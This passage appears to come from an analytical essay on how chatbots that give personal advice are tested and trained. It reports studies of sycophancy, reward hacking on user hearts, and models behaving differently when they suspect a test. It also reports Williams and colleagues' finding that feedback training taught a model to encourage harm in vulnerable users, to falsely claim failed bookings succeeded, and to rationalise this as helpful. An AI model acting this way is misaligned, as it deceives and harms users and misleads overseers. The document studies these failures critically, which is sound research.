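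A small calculation shows why the quality of the experts matters so much. Let *v* be the correlation between the experts' ratings and how well the responses really work. If a model's ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.87, as Claude's did, then its own correlation with what works must lie within

0.87*v* ± 0.49 × √(1 − *v*²)

where 0.49 is √(1 − 0.87²). If the experts are very good, with *v* at 0.8, the model's correlation is between 0.40 and 0.99, so close agreement guarantees that the model is fairly good too. If *v* is only 0.4, the range is from −0.10 to 0.80. The model could then be much better than the experts or no use at all, and the test would give it the same score in either case. For teamwork in general, *v* may be fairly high. For performance reviews after a death in the family, we have little idea what it is.

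A person's score may also predict behavior for reasons that don't apply to a model. In Motowidlo's theory, agreeable people are more likely to believe that agreeable responses work, and presumably they also behave more agreeably. Lievens and Motowidlo cite studies in which people who rated helpful actions as more effective also behaved more helpfully in role-plays. A model may pick the response experts prefer without being inclined to respond that way itself. The test also makes the task easier by stating the relevant facts and supplying the responses. Mittelstädt and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the test's validity in people may not carry over to chatbots. To find out, researchers would have to compare many models' scores with how those models conduct real conversations and how the people they talk to fare.

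## Written advice, conversations and their effects on people

When a manager asks a chatbot for help, the chatbot has to write advice rather than choose from four responses, and reply to whatever the manager says next. The manager then has to act on the advice. Researchers have studied each of these steps, though rarely with the same models, and good results at one step have poorly predicted good results at the next.

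### Advice written from scratch

*When AI Gives Advice* compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the users of r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each of 50 posts, the researchers collected the comment with the most votes, another popular comment and a reply from each model. The 161 raters were mostly teachers, health workers and others whose jobs involve giving advice. The paper calls them experts but acknowledges that they may not technically be experts. The raters didn't know who had written each response. On average, they scored the models' replies higher than the top comments for effectiveness, clarity, respect and fit to the person's situation. The models' lead grew when raters considered which advice would help most over several months.

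GPT-5 was newer and did better on general benchmarks, but it scored slightly below GPT-4o on almost everything except sycophancy, where it did slightly better.

The models' lead may be partly due to length. In a second experiment, 49 other raters compared edited versions of replies to 25 of the posts. The top Reddit comments on these posts averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies 191. When a model revised the Reddit comments freely, they grew to 317 words, and raters ranked them best overall. When it made only the changes that the first group of raters had asked for, the comments stayed at about 120 words, and raters ranked them last. Longer advice may be more thorough, but the experiment doesn't show whether raters preferred it because it was more thorough or because it seemed so.

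Self-discipline is also a fairly easy subject, because someone who wants to get up earlier, unlike the manager, doesn't need to guess what anyone else is thinking.

### When the facts settle nothing

Yuan and colleagues tested models on situations that depended on another person's unknown intentions. Of the 72 replies, 9 left those intentions open. The other 63 used words like "maybe" or "it seems" but still built the answer around one interpretation. One prompt described a woman who laughed at everything the user said all evening and then left without mentioning meeting again. Gemini took the laughter as a strong sign of interest.

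Half of the prompts came from someone involved in the situation, and the other half came from an outsider describing a comparable situation. Models expanded on the narrator's suspicion in 13 of 36 replies to people involved and 7 of 36 replies to outsiders. They replaced it with a different but equally confident story in 3 replies to people involved and 6 to outsiders. Differences this small could be chance. If they are real, the manager might be told that the employee is indeed struggling, while a colleague who describes the same two missed deadlines might be told that the manager is worrying too much.

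### Taking the asker's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models told people they had acted well. They used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had decided against the writer in every post they chose, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting an old supervisor's signature onto a document.

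A model that blamed everyone would have scored perfectly on the forum posts, so those posts test for only one kind of error. The 47 percent is a share of only the replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and most replies to those statements did neither. Still, half is a high rate of siding with people whom a crowd of strangers found at fault.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. Some participants imagined themselves in one of the forum conflicts and read a single reply. Others recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. In each experiment, the AI either endorsed what the person had done or disapproved of it.

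| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after endorsement | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received endorsing replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received disapproving ones. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Labeling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

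The percentages compare endorsement with disapproval, so they don't show how either compares with no advice. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues considered adding neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and an apology isn't always owed. The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot can tell them. Nobody checked whether participants apologized in real life or how the other person responded.

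People rated the endorsing replies, which made them less conciliatory, 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and were more willing to seek advice there again. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports a similar pattern in an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases the conversations undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively.

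### Reading emotions and replying to them

A chatbot could avoid flattery and still be bad at talking to someone who is upset. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on both understanding emotions and responding to them. In 300 questions with set answers, the models had to name an emotion, predict one, judge how serious a crisis was or pick the most suitable response to a social dilemma. For another 180 items, each model wrote a reply to someone in distress, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the replies in pairs. The researchers turned these comparisons into ratings of the kind used in chess. The English results were:

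| Model | Questions with set answers | Rank for written replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 2 |
| GLM 4.5 | 44% | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 9 |

Apart from Qwen3, which came last in both columns, the models' order in one column is almost the reverse of their order in the other. Across all nine models, the correlation between accuracy scores and reply ratings is about −0.1 in English and −0.2 in Chinese. With so few models, a moderate positive correlation is still possible, but these figures give no reason to expect that a model with a high test score will write good replies.

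Hidden emotions were the hardest part of the test. In one item, a senior colleague dismisses a proposal as immature, and the junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior colleague felt wronged, but the answer key listed dissatisfied. No model got more than 38 percent of these items right in English, though choosing among 62 emotions made the task demanding.

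GPT-5 lost many comparisons because it acknowledged the feeling briefly and then gave a structured list of options. But its English replies ranked second for helping people cope with an emotion, so a model can also be better at some parts of a single conversation skill than others.

The winning replies were not clearly better for the person. In one item, a woman has prepared an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift. Doubao wrote that he could remember a colleague's occasion "yet somehow forgot your most important day". Lv and colleagues praise this reply for putting her hurt into words. But Doubao had only her side of the story, and a reply that sharpens her grievance resembles those that made Cheng's participants less willing to make peace. GPT-5's suggestions for how to talk to him were less moving but might have done the marriage more good. The ratings can't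 settle this because they came from another model, Gemini, which saw only the text. The researchers chose it partly because its judgments matched those of professional counselors, who also saw only the text.

### When the person pushes back

Lv and colleagues scored single replies, so their test can't show what happens when the person disagrees. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for advice about their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. Both rates are well below the 51 percent that Cheng and colleagues found, but Cheng and colleagues used only cases in which readers had found the person at fault, while Anthropic sampled ordinary requests. The two studies also used different definitions and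 models.

The rate was 18 percent when people pushed back against what Claude had told them and 9 percent when they didn't. They pushed back most often about relationships. A manager who objects that the chatbot doesn't know an employee may therefore get a more agreeable second answer, even though the objection adds no facts about the employee.

Anthropic then built a harder test from conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. It gave a newer model the first part of such a conversation as if the model had written Claude's side, and graded how it continued. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. When one person asked whether their texts were clingy, an older model changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the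 person had described. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations containing this kind of pressure, but it doesn't claim that this training caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the versions.

Some problems appear only as a conversation goes on. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tried out a relationship-advice chatbot on 119 people and noticed that it sometimes escalated the emotional content of the conversation. They changed its instructions before starting the main study. A test that scores one reply at a time could easily have missed the escalation.

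Models may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. During evaluations, recent models sometimes generate text saying that they may be in a test. Nobody knows how much the appearance of a test affects their advice about grief or marriage. But a model could be less sycophantic in a test it recognizes than with a real user, so low rates of sycophancy on artificial tests are weaker evidence than low rates in ordinary use. Tests built from real conversations, like Anthropic's, are probably harder to recognize.

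### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

In a UK AI Security Institute trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned participants to eight advice groups and one hobby group in July 2025. The advice groups differed in whether GPT-4o received extra safety instructions, whether it had to suggest specific actions, and whether it was given personal details that participants had provided beforehand. About 95 percent of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks after the conversation.

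In the eight advice groups, 75.6 percent of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Among people with the most serious problems, 62 percent still followed the advice. People were no less likely to follow advice with large or hard-to-reverse consequences than trivial advice. But Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and others in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

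When GPT-4o had personal details about people, 77.7 percent followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it didn't. The first group's well-being at follow-up was also a little higher than the second's, but no higher than the hobby group's.

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, perhaps because talking about problems is less pleasant than talking about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about one. If this one does, any average advantage of advice over the hobby chat is very likely tiny. Depression or anxiety became noticeably worse for roughly 6 to 8 percent of people, at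 similar rates in all groups.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same gap in the hobby group was, if anything, larger (0.17 points against 0.11). Readiness to change is a likely confounder, since people who are ready may both act on suggestions and feel better for other reasons.

This result doesn't rule out that some of the advice was useful. The control group also had a friendly conversation, so the trial doesn't compare advice with nothing, although well-being in both groups returned to about where it had started. Advice could also help someone settle a quarrel with a sister without making them sleep better or like work more. The questionnaires went only to the person who asked for advice. If a manager followed good advice and a grieving employee had an easier month, his score would not include her relief, and advice that made him feel better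 at her expense would still raise it.

The low rate of harmful advice, 0.09 percent of messages, is also less reliable than it looks. To train their classifier, the researchers had clinicians, career coaches and family counselors rate sample replies from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The professionals often disagreed, with agreement between 0.11 and 0.35, depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers excluded the raters who agreed least with the others and removed the replies on which the rest disagreed. This gives the classifier clearer examples to learn from but leaves out contested advice, much as test developers drop items on which experts disagree. The researchers also reviewed only the messages that the classifier flagged, so the rate excludes any harmful advice it missed. If licensed professionals can't agree on which replies are harmful,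 a low rate is mostly evidence that GPT-4o avoided obvious mistakes.

Besides the single session, several features of the trial limit how widely its results apply. The model dates from May 2024. A filter replaced flagged messages before anyone saw them, and ordinary chatbots may not have such a filter. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

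### Days and weeks of use

Newer studies have begun to follow people who use a chatbot repeatedly. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations for some participants and to information from a survey for others, and for the rest it started afresh each day. How close people felt to it, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on the information it had about them. Talking to it also affected how willing they were to ask other people for advice. The study doesn't show whether anyone's relationships improved, because it had no group without a chatbot and mainly examined people's attitudes to the AI and what they told it.

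Sycophancy may do more damage over a longer period. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to a sycophantic AI as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, and may have come to find friends who sometimes disagree harder work. When participants could choose a style, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

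An experiment in France in 2026 suggests that the problem may go beyond flattery. Researchers asked some adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. They also ate more dinners alone, so their behavior changed as well as their feelings. But the researchers told them to talk to an AI every day whether or not they had anything to discuss, which is different from asking for advice when a problem comes up.

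### Apps built for mental health

Trials of purpose-built systems have had better results. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) studied an AI-powered app with 1,964 Mexican women who had mild to severe psychological distress. Access to the app improved their mental health by 0.3 standard deviations over six months, which means that a randomly chosen woman with access would be doing better than a randomly chosen woman without it about 58 percent of the time. Women with access also missed less work, which is much closer to an outcome in someone's life than a rating of a conversation is. They slept better too, and the researchers found no evidence of harm.

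The trials differ in too many other ways to show that specialized design explains their different results. The Mexican women were in distress and so had more room to improve than the general population in the British trial. They also had the app for six months, while the British participants had a chatbot for 20 minutes. An app may include exercises, reminders and other features besides conversation, and any of these could have helped.

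The choice of control group also affects what a trial measures. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth built to treat mental health problems, users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) describes a six-week trial of another app, Flourish, with 486 American students, which also used a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no attention and know that they are missing something. A comparison with them therefore measures every effect of using an app, including the hope that it will work. Luettgau and colleagues' hobby group also got attention and a pleasant conversation, so their trial comes closer to measuring the effect of the advice itself.

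UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study of first-year university students in which texting with another person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, though the chatbot seemed to ease bad moods. The students had plenty of people around them, and the study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, says chatbots might be more valuable for isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

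Developers could learn more about outcomes by asking their users. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts don't show how people acted on Claude's guidance, and it proposes interviewing them afterwards. In the manager's case, an interviewer could ask a month later how the review went, and ideally ask the employee too. Claude would get feedback from consequences only if Anthropic used the answers to train it.

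## Training on the reactions and outcomes of real users

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want developers to train models on what happens after people take the models' advice. They write that rewards now come mostly from "human prejudgement", meaning people's verdicts on a model's output before its effects are known. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which are based on measured effects. For example, a health assistant could earn a reward when its user sleeps better or reports less headache pain.

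### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton's main argument is that a model trained on people's ratings won't find a better strategy if the raters don't recognize it as better. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, discovered strategies that changed how people play, because its reward came from winning and not from experts' opinions of its moves. They add that a model trained on the reasoning of 1,000 years ago would have explained physics in terms of gods, and that only interacting with the world could have corrected it. The same would apply to any mistakes about grief that most counselors share.

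Sutton goes further in the interview with Patel, arguing that text can't even give a model a starting point. He says prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and in text prediction there is no right reply to guess. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he also rejects artificial data as a substitute for experience. He says that other people's minds matter to us, and that nobody can generate data about what is going on in them.

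Patel replies in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is itself reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, and that it helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. Mathematics supports the second claim. AlphaProof, the first program to reach a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by practicing against a program that checks proofs. Sutton answers that mathematics only requires working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned.

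The other reply is stronger. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how people in the Arctic learn to hunt seals and prepare the meat without poisoning themselves. No individual could work all of this out, so learners copy their elders and benefit from many generations of trial and error. Sutton accepts this account but considers such learning a small addition to trial and error. Accepting it still concedes a lot about whether judgment can come from text, because it means a learner can get ground truth through other people's experience. The comparison is limited, though, because hunters who made mistakes went hungry or got sick, whereas people who say the wrong thing to a bereaved colleague often never find out. They may therefore pass on bad habits along with good ones.

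The ceiling argument therefore applies to advice at least as much as to chess. The claim that there is no right reply applies less well, since the employee will be better or worse off whether or not anyone measures it. But people may disagree about how to weigh her peace of mind against her pay, and Silver and Sutton don't settle this. Their list of possible rewards includes health metrics, which are outcomes, and "likes", which are reactions. They suggest letting the user's satisfaction adjust how a model combines these signals. That could work for someone learning Spanish, but the manager's satisfaction is a poor guide to what helps the employee.

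### From a reaction to a reward

Developers already have many user reactions and can use them in preference training in place of raters' rankings. The reward model then learns to predict which replies users will like. Once the developer releases the newly trained language model, users react to its replies too.

This is consequence feedback, because the model's own replies caused the reactions, but it comes in batches. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, explains in the Sequoia interview that updating a whole model on one example damages what it already knows. He cites the code editor Cursor, whose developers collect data from many users and then update the model once. A single manager's report would hardly change the model.

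Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe such a loop at Meta. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each:

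| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 10% more | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Relationship support was among the uses where hearts increased most. The helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in the middle version and 16 percent in the last one. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so the last version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who had not finished.

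Both trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half as often. In one example, a user says that the day is going badly. The ordinary reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the reply with the higher predicted score offers encouragement and a list of resources. Many of the lost questions were probably empty ones like "How can I help you further?" But a chatbot can learn whether the employee trusts her manager only by asking, and users seldom react to a question with a heart.

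A different signal would have the opposite effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the two user signals that worked reliably was whether the person wrote again within ten minutes. By that measure, a reply fails if it gives a manager a good answer and the manager leaves to talk to the employee. The researchers found user signals noisy and used them only to select training examples, while the main reward came from annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. Seven of the eight released versions raised engagement in week-long tests. Engagement was the stated goal, so these results don't show whether anyone's life improved.

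### Manipulating simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model toward replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

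| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
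| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. They also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers repeated the therapy setting with mostly sensible users, since it may be unrealistic for every user to reward bad advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while it behaved properly with the rest. It did this even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

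A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 98 percent of users approve of honest replies 80 percent of the time and of harmful ones 20 percent of the time, and the other 2 percent do the reverse. A model that is always honest gets approval in 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 20 = 78.8 percent of conversations, and a model that always encourages harm gets 21.2 percent. A model that is honest with the first group and encourages harm in the second gets 80 percent. That is only 1.2 points more than the always-honest model, but reinforcement learning favors even small gains. In the manager's case, a model could learn to give honest advice to most people and excuses to those who sound afraid of the conversation.

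Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed in ordinary safety training, which made up as much as three quarters of the data in some runs. It barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so it could have given a developer false confidence.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from traveling, which is harder to notice.

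Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on approval. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as the original model's. The training also affected the reasons the model gave. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments can't show how common the problem would be in practice, because the researchers chose which users would reward harm. They admit that the setting with advice on actions is unrealistic. They did not use real people because repeated releases would be expensive and giving people such advice could be unethical. But their finding about the 2 percent makes realism less important, since a developer with millions of users will almost certainly have some who approve of advice that is bad for them.

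### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something milder soon happened to real users, after OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within three days the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

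The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, including some to the model's memory of users, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account describes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the ratings are a likely cause but not the only possible one.

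Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in a randomized comparison and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to follow the users' reactions over the experts' verdicts.

The comparison with users was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used in training. A model that had learned to win approval by acting against people's interests would have passed easily. The experts were right in this case, even though users' reactions come later than experts' verdicts and so might be expected to be a better guide to outcomes. OpenAI has since said that it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction and will block a release over its testers' concerns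 even when user ratings are good.

### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message often explains what was wrong with a reply, which a thumbs-down doesn't. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with some correction or clarification in about 27 percent of their messages and expressed praise in only 1.25 percent. *WildReward* (2026) applied a narrower definition of feedback to 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 17 percent were negative and about 82 percent contained no clear feedback. Some of the negative messages were complaints about correct refusals.

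Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory reply in light of the user's correction, and then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. When ten people compared replies, the trained model beat the original model 72.6 percent of the time. The improvement depended heavily on filtering. When the researchers kept all the rewrites, the gain on their automatic test of user preference shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filters used reward models, which are normally trained on raters' judgments, so the method still relied on other people to decide which users to learn from.

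Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites. They show the model the user's next message and check how this changes the probability of each token in the reply it had already given:

signal = log [p(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) / p(token, given the conversation alone)]

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. If a user asks for a one-word answer, gets a sentence and complains, the extra words get a negative signal. If the user's next message is unrelated, the signal is close to zero. Training one model this way on 14,000 real conversations raised its win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 49.3 to 51.9 percent.

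The method can go wrong with advice in a way that is hard to detect. Suppose the chatbot suggests asking the employee what she wants, and the manager replies, "I can't ask her that, just help me write an email." If adding this message to the model's context lowers the probability of a token in the suggestion from 20 to 5 percent, the signal is log(0.05 / 0.20) = −1.39, and the model becomes less likely to suggest asking. That change would be right if the employee has told him not to ask again and wrong if he is only nervous, but the message is the same in both cases.

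Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, their method maximizes how much the person in the conversation values the reply. That person is the manager, and the employee has no influence on the training. They warn that users' messages could reward misleading or unsafe replies, and that the method can't by itself distinguish good influences from bad ones.

### Why outcomes are harder to use

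If reactions are such a poor guide, a developer might prefer to train on outcomes. Delay is the first difficulty. Whether the employee has recovered or resigned may not be clear for four months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or one about every two and a half months, so by then the advice would have come from an outdated version. Han and colleagues considered rewarding their model when users were still active a week or two later, but they caution that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a single reply. (A user's return is not a benefit to the user either.)

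Outcomes also have many causes. The employee's recovery depends on her family, her health, her workload and perhaps help from colleagues. The chatbot's advice is a small influence among these, and it affects her only through how the manager interprets it. A developer can estimate the advice's effect by assigning different advice at random and comparing average outcomes, but that takes many people.

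Random assignment doesn't correct for people who never report back. Suppose two kinds of advice each work for 60 of every 100 managers. After the first kind, 20 percent of managers answer a follow-up question, whatever the result. After the second, 20 percent of those with a good result answer, but only 10 percent of those with a bad result do, because they are annoyed with the chatbot. For every 100 managers given each kind, the developer receives 12 good reports and 8 bad ones about the first, and 12 good and 4 bad about the second. The second kind therefore seems to work 75 percent of the time and the first 60 percent. Asking more people would only make the developer more confident in this false difference.

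Privacy is a particular problem when advice concerns someone else. The manager can agree to a follow-up survey, but the employee never used the chatbot. Asking her how the review went would reveal that her manager had discussed her bereavement with a chatbot. Without her answer, the developer has only the manager's impression, and the employee may have good reasons to hide her feelings from him.

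Finally, somebody has to receive the worse advice before a model can learn that it is worse. AlphaZero could try moves that experts considered foolish because losing a game hurts nobody. A developer can reasonably assign advice at random when informed people disagree, as they might about postponing the review. It can't ethically test advice that experts consider harmful, even though the experts are sometimes wrong. Experts' judgments therefore limit which outcomes anyone can observe, which brings back part of the ceiling that Silver and Sutton wanted to remove.

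### How many people it would take

Suppose a developer can solve these problems well enough to compare two versions of a chatbot, and measures each user's well-being a month later. By the same statistical standards as in the calculation about therapists' opening sessions, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

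| Difference (*d*) | Chance that a random person from the better group is better off than one from the other | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | About 390 |
| 0.05 | 51.4% | About 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | About 157,000 |

A single conversation probably has a small effect, if it has any. The UK advice trial, with 2,302 participants, was too small to detect an effect of 0.05 reliably. The 12,600 people needed would be hard for an academic team to recruit, but not for a large developer. If only one user in ten answered the survey, the developer would have to ask 126,000 people, or about one in 4,000 of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Developers already run randomized comparisons on this scale to count heart and thumb reactions. Measuring well-being before the conversation as well as after it would cut the required numbers by about half if the two measurements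 had a correlation of 0.7.

A developer could find out whether a general habit, such as asking one question before giving advice, leaves people slightly better off on average. Situational judgment is harder to test because it depends on knowing when the habit is wrong. Suppose that asking helps employees who trust their manager and hurts those who don't, and that the two groups are equally common. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between the two effects takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of that size, or about 25,000 per group. If ten yes-or-no facts could matter, they form 1,024 combinations, and testing the advice separately in each would take about 13 million answers. No developer will get that many from managers with a grieving employee. Even a model trained on outcomes would therefore have to judge most situations by their resemblance to others, and it would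 probably learn largely from text which situations are alike.

### What developers hear about now

Without such studies, developers learn about outcomes mostly when something goes badly wrong and a user complains, a journalist or researcher files an incident report, or a family sues. These accounts can be far more detailed than a survey answer, particularly when a court orders a company to hand over whole conversations. They can also reveal harms that a trial would miss. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial of 6,300 people has about a 6 percent chance of including even one such case.

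But these reports are skewed in the same way as other written accounts, because hardly anyone tells a company that a performance review went a little better than expected. People also don't usually complain about advice that was slightly too timid, since they never learn what better advice would have done. The reports also don't show how many similar conversations ended well, or whether the person would have come to harm anyway.

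A developer that learns only from these cases will tend to become too cautious. A franker version of a chatbot might make a hard month somewhat easier for 50,000 employees and contribute to five disasters. The disasters might be reason enough to withdraw it, but the developer would have to decide without knowing about the 50,000 employees it helped. The safest response to a lawsuit is often a rule such as always recommending professional help. A manager who follows that advice and still doesn't know what to say the next morning won't sue, so the developer won't learn that the advice wasn't enough.

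## Training on simulated consequences

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by simulating the consequences. A second language model plays the other person in the conversation, or predicts what happens afterward, and the model being trained gets a reward that depends on the outcome. No real employee has to receive bad advice, nobody waits four months for the result, and the model being trained can try a hundred different suggestions on the same imaginary person. But the consequences of its actions are text generated by the second model, so what the first model learns can be only as good as the second model's predictions about people.

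### Hindsight simulation

Liang and colleagues designed RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) to deal with raters who score advice before anyone has acted on it and whose predictions the advice itself has influenced. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *s* be the true situation, including facts the person doesn't know, and *z* the person's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is how well things will go, on average, for someone who acts in that state of mind in that situation. Then

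foresight value = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from *b*(*s* | *z*)

hindsight value = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from *P*(*s* | *w*)

Here *b* is what the rater believes about the situation after the conversation, so the chatbot can change *b* through what it says. *P* is what the simulator predicts from *w*, the information the developer gives the simulator. The developer can leave the conversation out of *w*.

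Suppose that postponing the review would help 40 percent of employees like this one. The chatbot assures the manager that the employee will be relieved, and he comes to believe that the chance is 80 percent. If a good result counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the foresight value of the advice is 0.8 and its hindsight value is 0.4. Only immediate ratings would reward the chatbot for the assurance. To apply the method here, a developer could have one model play the manager and another play the employee, who sees only what the manager says to her, so that the chatbot's assurance can't affect how she takes the news.

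The simulator may still be wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that its errors don't depend on the chatbot's output, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions. That removes the reward for overselling. But if the simulator overestimates how well postponing turns out, the chatbot will still learn to recommend it.

They also prove how far ahead a simulation has to run. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after *N* steps leaves out at most γ^(*N* + 1) of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. With weekly steps and γ = 0.9, stopping after four weeks leaves out up to 59 percent, and stopping after 26 weeks up to 6 percent. They assume the simulated future is accurate, but predictions about a grieving person presumably get worse with every week.

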